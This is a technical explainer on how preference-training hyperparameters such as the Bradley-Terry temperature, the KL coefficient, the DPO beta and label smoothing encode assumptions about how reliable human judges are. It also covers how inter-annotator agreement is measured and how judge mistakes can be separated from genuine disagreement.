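# What preference-learning hyperparameters assume about the reliability of human judges

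## How preference training works and where it makes assumptions about judges

Preference training adjusts a language model's behaviour using people's choices between alternative answers. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and, usually, to follow instructions from examples. It uses comparisons because many qualities that users want, such as a suitable tone or a sense of what to leave out, are hard to state as rules, but people can often tell which of two answers is better when they see them side by side.

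The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: training a model that can follow instructions, collecting preferences to train a second model that scores answers, and optimising the first model against those scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that reaches the same goal without the scoring model. Both methods depend on a mathematical model of how people choose, and the constants in that model imply something about how reliable those people are.

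### From a judge's choice to a trained model

Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label recording which one a judge chose. The judge, or annotator, may be a hired worker, a researcher, or another language model. According to Lambert, language models now supply the labels in most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods. Some projects ask judges how strongly they prefer an answer, but the most common practice is to record only which answer they chose. The label then doesn't show whether the judge hesitated or whether another judge would have chosen differently.

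*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the preference for one answer over another as the share of humans who would choose it (the vote share, q). It treats each label as a single random draw from that population. If 80 of every 100 judges would choose the first answer, q is 0.8, and one judge in five will produce a label favoring the second.

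To get from such choices to a score, nearly all preference training uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams. It gives each answer a number r, its reward, and states that

P(a judge chooses answer 1) = σ((r₁ − r₂)/s), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The constant s is the temperature, or noise scale. When two answers have equal rewards, judges choose each one half the time. When the rewards differ by s, judges choose the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a difference of 2s and 95% for 3s. These percentages depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change them.

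Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give assumptions about judges under which this formula is exact. They assume that every answer has a fixed true reward, and that each judge perceives it with a personal bias added and picks the answer that looks better. The difference between the two biases must follow a logistic distribution (a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one), with the same spread for every prompt and pair. They add that the formula also follows if the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random. A good fit therefore does not show whether the data came from many consistent judges who differ from one another or from a single judge whose choices vary.

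The model also rules out circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles, along with judges who want different things, among the known violations of the model's assumptions.

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Its training follows the principle of maximum likelihood: find the rewards under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. In practice the software minimises the negative log-likelihood, which works as a penalty for surprise. For each pair it takes the probability that the model gave to the label the judge actually recorded, and charges minus the logarithm of that probability. A label to which the model gave 90% costs 0.11, one to which it gave 50% costs 0.69, and one to which it gave 10% costs 2.30.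 Written out, the loss for one pair is

−log σ((r(chosen) − r(rejected))/s).

Most papers leave s out, which amounts to setting it to 1. The omission is harmless at this step, because halving both s and every reward leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. For the same reason, s cannot be estimated from the labels alone. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that estimating it requires a reward function whose scale is already known. The value of s matters once another part of training depends on the size of the rewards, as the next step does.

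In that step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score well. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for holding the model back while this happens. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it has seen, and without restraint the language model can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The objective therefore includes a penalty:

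maximise (average reward) − λ · KL(trained model ‖ reference model).

The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from this copy. It is the average, over answers the trained model writes, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its reference probability. Training maximizes average reward minus λ times this divergence, where λ is the KL coefficient. In the exact solution, each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescaled so that all probabilities sum to 1. A reward advantage of 1 therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by about 2.7 when λ is 1, and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

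DPO runs this solution backwards. If the rewards determine the best model, then the model's probabilities reveal the rewards, up to an amount that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels when two answers meet in a pair. What remains is the log-ratio gap,

Δ = log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)],

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and π_ref the probability under the reference model. Δ is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. Substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss,

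−log σ(βΔ),

in which the DPO coefficient β equals λ/s. Rafailov and colleagues keep s at 1, so their β is simply the KL coefficient. Training on this loss needs no separate reward model, and the language model does not have to write new answers along the way.

### What the constants in a loss imply

Both losses are the negative logarithm of a label's probability under some model of judges. Using such a loss means assuming that judges produce labels the way the model describes, and each constant inside the logarithm is part of that assumption. Changing a constant changes which population of judges the loss would be correct for.

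The claim determines where training converges. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss brings the predicted choice probabilities as close as the model allows, in KL divergence, to the actual ones in the data. The match is exact if the actual probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry form and the model is flexible enough. For a single pair, with s at 1, *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that the reward gap converges to log(q/(1 − q)), so a pair with q at 0.8 should end with a gap of log 4, or about 1.39. Given enough labels on each pair, the plain loss therefore reproduces disagreement accurately without correction.

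Reward-model data seldom look like that. Sun and colleagues point out that each pair of answers typically gets only one comparison. If the one judge who saw the pair with q at 0.8 chose the first answer, the dataset holds a hard label, which counts the first answer as the winner with probability 1. The table compares the loss on that label with the average loss over all the judges who might have seen the pair.

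| Predicted probability that a judge chooses answer 1 | Loss on the single label | Average loss over all judges (q = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 1.38 |

If 80% of judges prefer one response, the loss averaged over all judges is lowest when the model predicts 80%. With only a single label, the loss keeps shrinking as the predicted probability of the labelled choice approaches 100%. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) makes the same observation about a dataset of one comparison. A prediction of 100% would be right only if every judge made that choice, so training on one hard label amounts to assuming that all judges agree.

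Collecting a few more labels does not reliably fix this. Three independent judges, each with an 80% chance of choosing the first answer, would all choose it 51% of the time (0.8³). Azar and colleagues use the same vote share to show that when the sample happens to be unanimous, the optimal language model gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the weight on the KL penalty.

Actual training stops well short of that extreme. It runs for a limited number of steps, and the model uses the same parameters for every pair, so opposite labels on similar pairs make its predictions less certain. Azar and colleagues think this protects RLHF more than DPO. The ideal rewards for unanimous data are infinite, but a real reward model learns finite ones, so the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. The degree to which a run treats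 its judges as unanimous is therefore partly an accidental result of training length and data, and partly a result of four settings.

Label smoothing trains the model towards a probability of 1 − ε for the chosen answer instead of 1. This implies that a fraction ε of the labels favour the wrong answer, on easy pairs as often as on hard ones. *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used training library, defines the setting this way for one of its losses, and PyTorch's *DPOLoss* describes it as "encoding uncertainty about the labels". Both libraries set it to 0 by default. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues explicitly assumed in 2017 that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model 90% of the time and otherwise answer at random.

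The temperature s sets how large a difference in reward must be before judges are assumed to choose consistently. A small s describes judges who notice slight differences, and a large s describes judges who are close to guessing unless the difference is large.

The KL coefficient λ encodes a different kind of assumption. In RLHF, it sets how much reward is needed to justify a departure from the reference model, and so how far training follows the judges. It is not part of the likelihood, so it implies nothing about any single label. In DPO, λ enters the likelihood through β, which combines it with the temperature. A β of 0.1 may mean a λ of 0.1 with s at 1, or a λ of 0.2 with judges twice as noisy.

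The loss subtracts a margin m from the reward gap, so the gap must be larger before the loss is small. The margin implies that a judge's choice is evidence of a difference of some size, much as in statistical models that let judges declare a tie.

None of the four accounts for judges wanting different things. Pooling many judges' labels is itself an assumption, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that the result is a single score that depends on how the pairs were sampled, the label model and the loss, rather than a neutral "human preference". DPO has the same problem, because it changes how the reward is computed but doesn't settle whose preferences count.

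Sun and colleagues question whether the probabilities matter, because a reward model needs only to rank answers correctly and an ordinary classifier can also do that. This is true when the scores are used only to pick the best of several finished answers. Under the KL-penalised objective, however, the size of a reward difference determines how far training moves the language model, and in DPO that size comes directly from the predicted choice probability. Two settings that rank every answer identically can therefore produce different models.

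People also choose these values for reasons unrelated to judges, such as steadier training or a better benchmark score. Lambert writes that the best β depends on the model and the data. DPO's inventors report that they "did not meaningfully tune" β for their summarisation experiment, in a passage quoted in *Direct Preference Optimization in One Minute*. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) observes that many users of the loss never mention the Bradley-Terry model. So "assumption" here means what a loss implies about judges, whatever the person who set its constants believes.

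### Symbols and clashing names

The letter β means different things in different papers. In DPO it controls how closely the trained model keeps to the reference model, with a higher value meaning less deviation, according to Hugging Face. In the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues it is the rationality coefficient, 1/s, which is zero for a judge who chooses at random and grows without limit as the judge becomes infallible. Someone who read the common DPO default of 0.1 as a rationality coefficient would conclude that only 52% of judges prefer a response with a reward advantage of 1. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the DPO β also contains λ.

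Other names overlap too. PyTorch calls the DPO coefficient a "temperature", while *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses "inverse temperature" for the constant that sets the strength of the KL penalty in a related method. Azar and colleagues write τ for the KL coefficient. All of these differ from the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is. The table gives the one meaning each symbol has from here on.

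| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| q | vote share | fraction of all judges who would choose the first answer of a given pair |
| A | agreement rate | probability that two judges choose the same answer in a pair |
| τ | persistent disagreement | part of disagreement that comes from stable differences between judges |
| ε | flip rate | probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the correct or intended one |
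| r | reward | numerical score of an answer |
| s | temperature, noise scale | reward difference needed before judges choose consistently; 1/s is the rationality coefficient |
| λ | KL coefficient | weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model |
| Δ | log-ratio gap | rise in the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference model |
| β | DPO coefficient | multiplier of Δ in the DPO loss, equal to λ/s |
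| m | margin | amount that the loss subtracts from the reward gap |

The vote share and the agreement rate differ even on a single pair. When q is 0.8, two judges drawn at random both choose the first answer with probability 0.64 and both choose the second with probability 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time.

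## Measuring how often judges agree

Most pairs get only one label, so researchers have to collect extra labels on some pairs to measure how reliable their judges are. The resulting agreement rate A is an average over pairs, so it can combine near-unanimity on easy pairs with near-guessing on hard ones. It also differs from the share of labels that are correct, and converting between the two requires assumptions about how judges make mistakes.

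### What to measure

The most direct measure is agreement between judges. Two people label the same 100 pairs without seeing each other's choices, and if they pick the same answer 72 times, A is 0.72. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree about half the time, so the baseline for A is 0.50 rather than zero.

Agreement with experts measures how often a judge makes the same choice as a more trusted person, usually a researcher who knows what the project wants. Suppose a crowdworker and a researcher choose the same answer in 63 of 100 pairs. If every pair has one right answer, exactly one person is wrong on each of the other 37, but we can't tell which from the count. Experts also disagree among themselves. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an OpenAI project in which hired labelers compared short summaries of Reddit posts. On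 one subset, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points respectively, so the researchers were not clearly less consistent than the labelers, but they disagreed too often for one researcher's choice to be treated as the right answer. Researchers' agreement with one another rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed together.

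Test-retest agreement is how often a judge repeats their own earlier choices, so measuring it requires only one person. If a judge relabels 50 pairs a week later and repeats 40 of the choices, the rate is 80%. This detects inconsistency but not bias, since a judge who always picks the longer answer would score 100%. Language models used as judges can be consistent and still agree only weakly with people. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, asked six models the same questions twice under identical conditions, and the models repeated their verdicts between 81% and 97% of the time on average. On a separate set of 120 pairs, the same models' agreement with people, corrected for chance, was only 0.21 to 0.32.

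Chance correction puts coin-tossing at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. The usual statistic for two judges is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (A − Aₑ)/(1 − Aₑ),

where Aₑ is the agreement the two would reach if each kept their overall habits but ignored the content of the pair. If both judges choose the first answer half the time, Aₑ is 0.5, and an A of 0.72 gives a κ of 0.44. When the order of the answers is random and neither judge favors a position, Aₑ is close to 0.5, and κ is roughly 2A − 1. If both judges choose the first answer 90% of the time out of habit, Aₑ is 0.82 whatever the order.

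Kappa can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) notes this problem for comparisons in which one model usually wins. Suppose two judges compare a new model with an old one on 100 prompts. Both prefer the new model on 84 prompts and the old one on 4, and they disagree on the other 12. Each judge chooses the new model 90 times in total. They agree on 88% of the prompts, but Aₑ is 0.82, so κ is only 0.33. If the researchers shuffle the order of the answers and record "first" or "second" instead of the model's name, the same votes give a κ of about 0.76.

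Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of judges per pair, which suits projects where each judge sees only part of the data. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For example, suppose three judges label the first of four pairs and all choose answer 1. Two judges label each of the other pairs. Both choose answer 2 on the second and fourth pairs, but they split on the third. Of the nine labels, the two on the third pair conflict, so observed disagreement is 2/9. Two labels drawn at random from the nine would differ with probability 5/9. Alpha is therefore 1 − (2/9)/(5/9), or 0.60.

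### What studies have found

Most published agreement rates for choices between two answers lie between 60% and 80%, and they vary largely because some pairs are harder to judge than others. In the summarisation project, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training corpus. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% when one was written by a human and the other by a weaker model. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent and dismissed the lowest-performing labelers, so an unselected group judging every pair would probably agree less.

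*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found an even wider gap. Its test suite, SAGE, has an easy part, where the answers come from six models of very different ability, and a hard part, where six answers come from a single model. Twenty graduate students compared answers to a sample of 50 questions. Verdicts on the same two answers differed 14.5% of the time on the easy part and 33.2% on the hard part, counting a tie as a third possible verdict.

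Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so these figures measure disagreement between judges, together with any effect of order, rather than how often individuals changed their minds. They correspond to agreement rates of about 86% and 67%. The best language model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had inconsistency rates of 7.2% and 25.0%, but the same model judged both orders, so the comparison favors the model.

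OpenAI's InstructGPT project covered a broader mix of tasks, from brainstorming to summarisation, with about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points. A second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the project's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The test measured sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different demographic groups, and these figures are no evidence that screening made labelers more alike.

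Anthropic chose its early crowdworkers for their writing quality rather than for how often they agreed with others. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, even though the dataset leaves out the weakest preferences. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, later had 33 graduate students relabel 720 pairs from this data, with two students labeling each pair. The students could also choose "no preference". The two gave the same label 59% of the time and chose opposite answers 19% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40.

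Including or excluding ties can change the measured agreement rate by almost 20 percentage points. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) counts the votes of 58 judges, mostly graduate students, both ways. With ties as a third option, the judges agreed 63% of the time on the first question of a conversation and 67% on the second. Without ties, the rates were 81% and 82%, but excluding them cut the first set from 721 votes to 479. The paper's case for using language models as judges rests partly on GPT-4's agreement with people, which was 85% without ties and matched the level among people. Feng and colleagues cite the 63% as a sign that human labels are noisy.

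Other studies confirm that ties cause much of the disagreement. Among the five people whose labels Casu and colleagues kept, 63% of disagreements were between someone who declared a tie and someone who picked a side. Alpha was 0.47 with ties included, while κ averaged 0.68 where both people picked a side. One compromise is to award half a point when only one judge declares a tie. Two annotators in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) scored 0.72 under that rule on 119 examples.

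Agreement also depends on what the judges are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but those who gave one overall preference agreed 61.7% of the time. Student annotators in *RMB* (2024) agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. The annotators in *HREF* (2024) all passed a qualification test on easy pairs, yet their agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task. A project that mixes tasks needs a separate agreement rate for each one, because the average may not be accurate for any of them.

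The highest published agreement figures come from data that researchers had already filtered for agreement. This data includes NVIDIA's HelpSteer sets, which Lambert counts as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), κ for helpfulness was 0.465 in the first round of ratings and 0.706 after NVIDIA removed untrusted annotators and kept the three ratings most in agreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports κ for preferences between answers at each stage of filtering. It was 0.489 in the raw data, 0.843 after NVIDIA kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped pairs that still varied widely, and 0.878 after it also dropped pairs with an average preference near zero. The κ of 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) was also measured after this kind of selection.

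Part of the increase comes from keeping only the most similar ratings. If five people toss coins, at least three will always get the same side, so keeping the three most similar results produces perfect agreement even though the tosses are random. The effect is weaker on HelpSteer's six-level scale with three to five judges, but it still raises agreement. The raw 0.489 is therefore the better guide to how a new judge would label a new pair. Higher agreement also isn't always worth the lost data. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering generally made their reward model less accurate.

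The HelpSteer statistic is also a weighted kappa, which penalizes disagreements by the square of their distance on the scale. The penalty when two judges call different answers "slightly better" is no larger than when they favor the same answer but disagree about whether it is slightly or much better. A weighted kappa therefore can't be converted into a rate of reversed labels.

### Judges compared with themselves

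Test-retest figures are less common. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) recruited people to compare pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, one answer drew on personal information. Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden.

| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Rate | 95% interval |
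|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The participants were judging which answer they themselves would prefer to receive, so differences in taste between people can't explain the changes. Some changes weren't reversals, because the scale included "about the same" and a move to that option counted as a failure to repeat the choice. The intervals in the table treat the 75 comparisons as independent, but only ten people made them, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Even so, the intervals for slight and strong preferences overlap widely, and the 15-point gap between them could be chance.

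A larger dataset supports the idea that stronger preferences are more reliable. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used HelpSteer3 pairs with at least three judges, hid one judge's answer, and kept the pairs where the others preferred the same response. The hidden judge was more likely to agree with the others when they had stated a stronger preference. When the researchers instead reused the votes that had produced the combined label, agreement was 100% at every strength, so such a check needs a judge whose vote did not contribute to the label.

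A judge's preferences can change as much with the form of the question as with the passage of time. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study also rated each answer on its own, in a separate session. The preferences implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choices 60% of the time, about as often as two different students matched each other.

### From agreement to a flip rate

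Label smoothing takes a flip rate ε, not an agreement rate. To convert one into the other, assume that each pair has one right answer, that every judge picks the wrong one with probability ε, and that one judge's mistakes are independent of another's. Two judges then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

A = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε).

Solving for the value of ε below one half gives

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1))/2.

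When A is 0.73, the judges disagree on 27% of pairs, but ε is only about 0.16, meaning that about 16% of labels are wrong. Each disagreement contains one wrong label and one right one, so disagreements contribute 13.5 percentage points of that error rate. The remaining 2.6 or so come from pairs on which both judges are wrong and therefore agree.

When judges are compared with experts, the experts' own error rate δ is a second unknown, and the same reasoning gives (1 − 2ε)(1 − 2δ) = 2A − 1. At the 63% agreement rate between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, the crowdworkers would be wrong 37% of the time if the researchers never erred, 31% if the researchers erred 16% of the time, and about 25% if both groups erred equally often.

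The summarisation data allow a test. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies an error rate ε of 0.168. A majority vote of three such labelers would be right with probability (1 − ε)³ + 3ε(1 − ε)², or 0.925. A single labeler also agreed with researchers 72% of the time, which implies the same error rate for researchers. The majority and a researcher should then agree about 78% of the time (0.925 × 0.832 + 0.075 × 0.168), close to the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues observed.

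The close match doesn't prove that judges are equally likely to err on every pair. Suppose half the pairs are so close that judges choose at random, and judges are always right on the other half. Agreement is 50% on the first half and 100% on the second, so A is 0.75. The mean error is 0.25, but the formula gives 0.15.

That extreme case would fail the summarisation test, because the majority of three coin tosses is as random as a single toss, so three labelers would match researchers no better than one. A milder mixture passes the test. If a fifth of the pairs are coin tosses and judges err 13% of the time on the rest, a single labeler agrees with researchers 72% of the time and a majority of three 77%, as observed. The mean error is then 0.20 instead of 0.17.

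When pairs vary in difficulty, the formula gives only a lower bound on the mean error, and its estimate is always too low. This is because agreement on a pair is (1 + (1 − 2ε)²)/2, and the average of a squared quantity is never smaller than the square of its average. If judges do no worse than chance on any pair, the mean error is at most 1 − A. It equals 1 − A when, on every pair, judges either never err or choose at random.

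| Source | Judges | A | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers, training corpus | 72% | 0.17–0.28 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labelers who produced training data | 72.6% | 0.16–0.27 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Separate group of labelers | 77.3% | 0.13–0.23 |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Graduate students and others, first question, ties excluded | 81% | 0.11–0.19 |

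Differences in skill between judges are less of a problem. If a project draws both judges at random from a large pool and difficulty is constant, the formula gives the pool's average error. Shared mistakes are more serious because they make judges look reliable. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Two judges who make that mistake will agree, and relabelling by similar people won't expose it. The formula also doesn't account for persistent disagreement, in which judges differ because they want different things.

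### A minimal protocol

The more pairs two judges both label, the more precisely a project can estimate A. Uncertainty in A carries over to the ε calculated from it. The table assumes an observed A of 0.72 and independent pairs.

| Pairs labelled twice | 95% interval for A | Corresponding ε from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63–81% | 0.11–0.24 |
| 200 | 66–78% | 0.12–0.22 |
| 400 | 68–76% | 0.14–0.20 |
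| 1,000 | 69–75% | 0.15–0.19 |

Four hundred pairs are a reasonable minimum. Beyond that, uncertainty about how difficulty varies matters more than sampling error. With 400 pairs, the lower and upper bounds still allow a mean error from 0.14 to 0.32.

1. Draw 400 pairs at random from the data intended for training, before any filtering and with no more than one pair per prompt. Give each to a second judge from the same pool, who can't see the first label. Use many different judges, because two people relabelling everything reveal only how those two compare.
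2. Give 200 of these pairs to two further judges. If judges err equally on every pair and A is 0.72, about 12% of the pairs will split two against two. If all disagreement comes from coin-toss pairs, about 21% will. Three labels per pair can't settle this, because A alone determines how often three judges are unanimous.
3. Ask the original judges to repeat 200 pairs after at least several days, with the order of the answers reversed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this design for ratings of how similar two answers were, and added pairs of identical answers to catch inattentive annotators.
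4. Have two experts label 100 of the pairs independently. The interval of about 9 points either way is too wide for setting ε, but it will reveal a large gap between the judges and the project's intentions, and the experts' agreement with each other gives a rough value for δ.
5. Let judges declare ties, and report A with and without them. Use the rate without ties in the formula, bearing in mind that it leaves out many of the hardest pairs.

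The simple intervals are too narrow when several comparisons share a prompt. An InstructGPT labeler ranked four to nine answers at a time, and each ranking produced 6 to 36 closely related comparisons. The remedy is to recompute A on many random resamples of whole prompts, as Casu and colleagues did for their agreement scores, and take the range that contains 95% of the results.

The full procedure needs 1,200 extra labels. In a timing study by Feng and colleagues, annotators averaged 7.3 minutes on an easy comparison and 10.4 on a hard one. At that pace, the labels would take roughly 150 to 210 hours. Comparing shorter answers would take less time. A project that has time for only the first step needs 400 labels, or about 50 to 70 hours at the same pace.

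## Separating mistakes from real disagreement

The flip rate formula treats every dissenting vote as a mistake. This assumption matters a lot when votes split evenly, because three very different groups of judges can produce an even split.

Suppose the two answers are proofs, and one contains a subtle error that none of the judges is trained to spot. Each judge guesses, and the votes split evenly. A right answer exists, so the remedy is to correct the labels. Someone who can check the proofs could do that. Collecting enough extra votes would also work if the judges lean even slightly towards the sound proof.

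Now suppose one answer is long and the other short, and half the judges always want detail while the other half always want brevity. Nobody has made a mistake, so more votes would only confirm the split, and an expert's ruling would replace one group's taste with the expert's own. The developer has to represent both views, perhaps by training the model to adapt to its user, or decide whose preference to follow.

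Finally, two answers may differ by only one comma. The judges would call it a tie, but the form has no tie option, so they pick one arbitrarily and the labels don't measure quality. Asking again with a tie option or a clearer question fixes this.

The type of task gives a first hint about whether to expect mistakes or real disagreement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale. It runs from tasks such as counting how often a name occurs in a document, where a dissenting label is an error to fix, to tasks such as identifying sexist language, where people draw on their own beliefs and experience and the spread of labels is worth keeping. They also warn against using ever stricter instructions to force agreement. They describe researchers who reached high agreement when classifying violence on television, but whose scheme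 put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll expect some plain error in even the most subjective task, so the type of task alone can't establish whether a particular split reflects a mistake or real disagreement.

### What one vote per judge can reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask how much can be determined from the votes alone. In their model, a judge shown a pair of answers prefers the first, prefers the second, or has no preference. A judge with no preference who must choose picks either answer with equal probability. Each judge also has stable characteristics, such as values, taste in style or a way of reading the instructions. For a given pair, these determine the probability p that the judge's recorded choice is the first answer.

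The average of p over all judges is the vote share q. Persistent disagreement measures how much p varies from judge to judge:

τ = 4 · Var(p).

The factor of 4 puts τ on a scale from 0 to 1. τ is 0 when every judge has the same p, and 1 when half the judges always choose the first answer and half always choose the second.

Most preference datasets contain one anonymous forced choice per judge. Each such vote favours the first answer with probability q, whatever lies behind it, so two populations with the same q produce statistically identical data. Saravanan and colleagues prove that these votes determine q and nothing more. If t is the share of responses that are hidden ties, the votes are compatible with every combination in which

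t ≤ 1 − |2q − 1| and τ ≤ 4q(1 − q) − t.

When q is 0.5, t can be anything from 0 to 1, and τ anything from 0 to 1 − t. The extremes are the three groups of judges described above.

| | All judges guess | Two opposed groups | Hidden ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistent disagreement τ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two different judges disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One judge, asked twice, disagrees | 50% | 0% | 50% |
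| Judges declare a tie when allowed | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Response | Correct the labels | Represent both views | Ask again or allow ties |

The same ambiguity affects lopsided votes. A vote share of 0.8 could come from judges who each choose the first answer 80% of the time, or from 80% who always choose the first answer and 20% who always choose the second. It could also come from 60% who always choose the first answer and 40% who have no preference and toss a coin.

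Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help separate mistakes from real disagreement. If two populations have the same vote split but the right response differs between them, any rule based on these votes alone will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them. It is also generous to assume that judges without a preference choose as if by flipping a fair coin. They may tend to pick the longer answer, or the one on the left, and then even the average direction of the votes is unreliable.

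### Asking the same judge twice

The table suggests a way out, since only the opposed groups repeat their choices every time. The exact relationship takes a few lines to derive. Two judges drawn at random disagree when one chooses the first answer and the other the second, which happens with probability

D(different judges) = 2q(1 − q).

A single judge who answers twice, with the second answer independent of the first, disagrees with themselves with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging over judges gives 2(q − E[p²]), where E[p²] is the average of p². By the definition of variance, E[p²] = q² + Var(p), so

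D(same judge) = 2q(1 − q) − 2 · Var(p).

Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves 2 · Var(p), which is half of τ:

D(different judges) − D(same judge) = τ/2.

In a hypothetical project, different judges disagree on 27% of pairs, and judges asked about the same pair again contradict themselves 15% of the time. The difference is 12 percentage points, so τ is 0.24, and stable differences between judges account for 12 of the 27 points of disagreement. Counting only the 15% as error lowers the flip rate from 0.16 to about 0.08. This is how often judges would depart from their own usual choice if they all did so at the same rate.

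The identity holds for each pair, so it also holds for averages over many pairs, as long as both rates cover the same pairs and the same pool of judges. But different patterns of disagreement can produce the same averages. A project would also get 27% and 15% if its judges split into two equal groups with firm, opposing preferences on 24% of the pairs and had no stable differences on the rest.

Judges who remember their first answers look more consistent than they are, which lowers the same-judge rate and inflates τ. If every judge is guessing, the true τ is 0, but if they also repeat half of their first answers from memory, they will contradict themselves only 25% of the time and τ will appear to be 0.5. If judges in the hypothetical project had repeated a fifth of their answers from memory, the true same-judge rate would be about 19% and τ about 0.17 instead of 0.24. Judges whose standards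 drift between sessions make τ look too low. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, advise putting at least 20 other items between the two showings and using separate sessions where possible.

Saravanan and colleagues estimate τ for a single pair by coding votes as +1 and −1, averaging the product of each judge's two answers, and subtracting the square of the average vote. This estimate is too low by 4q(1 − q)/n on average, where n is the number of individual votes. With four votes on an evenly split pair, the shortfall is 0.25, which is larger than τ in the example. Comparing only votes from different judges, as the identity above does, removes the bias.

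Precision is a bigger obstacle. Under the paper's cautious error bound, estimating one pair's τ to within 0.2 with 95% confidence takes roughly 900 repeated judgments and 3,500 single votes. Estimating an average τ across many pairs takes far fewer judgments. With 400 pairs to measure disagreement between judges and 200 to measure how consistently judges repeat their answers, the hypothetical τ of 0.24 would have a 95% interval of about 0.11 to 0.37, assuming the two samples are independent.

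Repeating questions isn't enough to distinguish guessing from hidden ties, because a judge who tosses a coin over a tie contradicts themselves as often as one who guesses. Judges also need the option to mark a tie. The paper combines both measurements in a rule, which is to ask again if the share of ties is above a threshold. Otherwise, the rule is to represent both views if τ is above a threshold and to correct the labels if it isn't.

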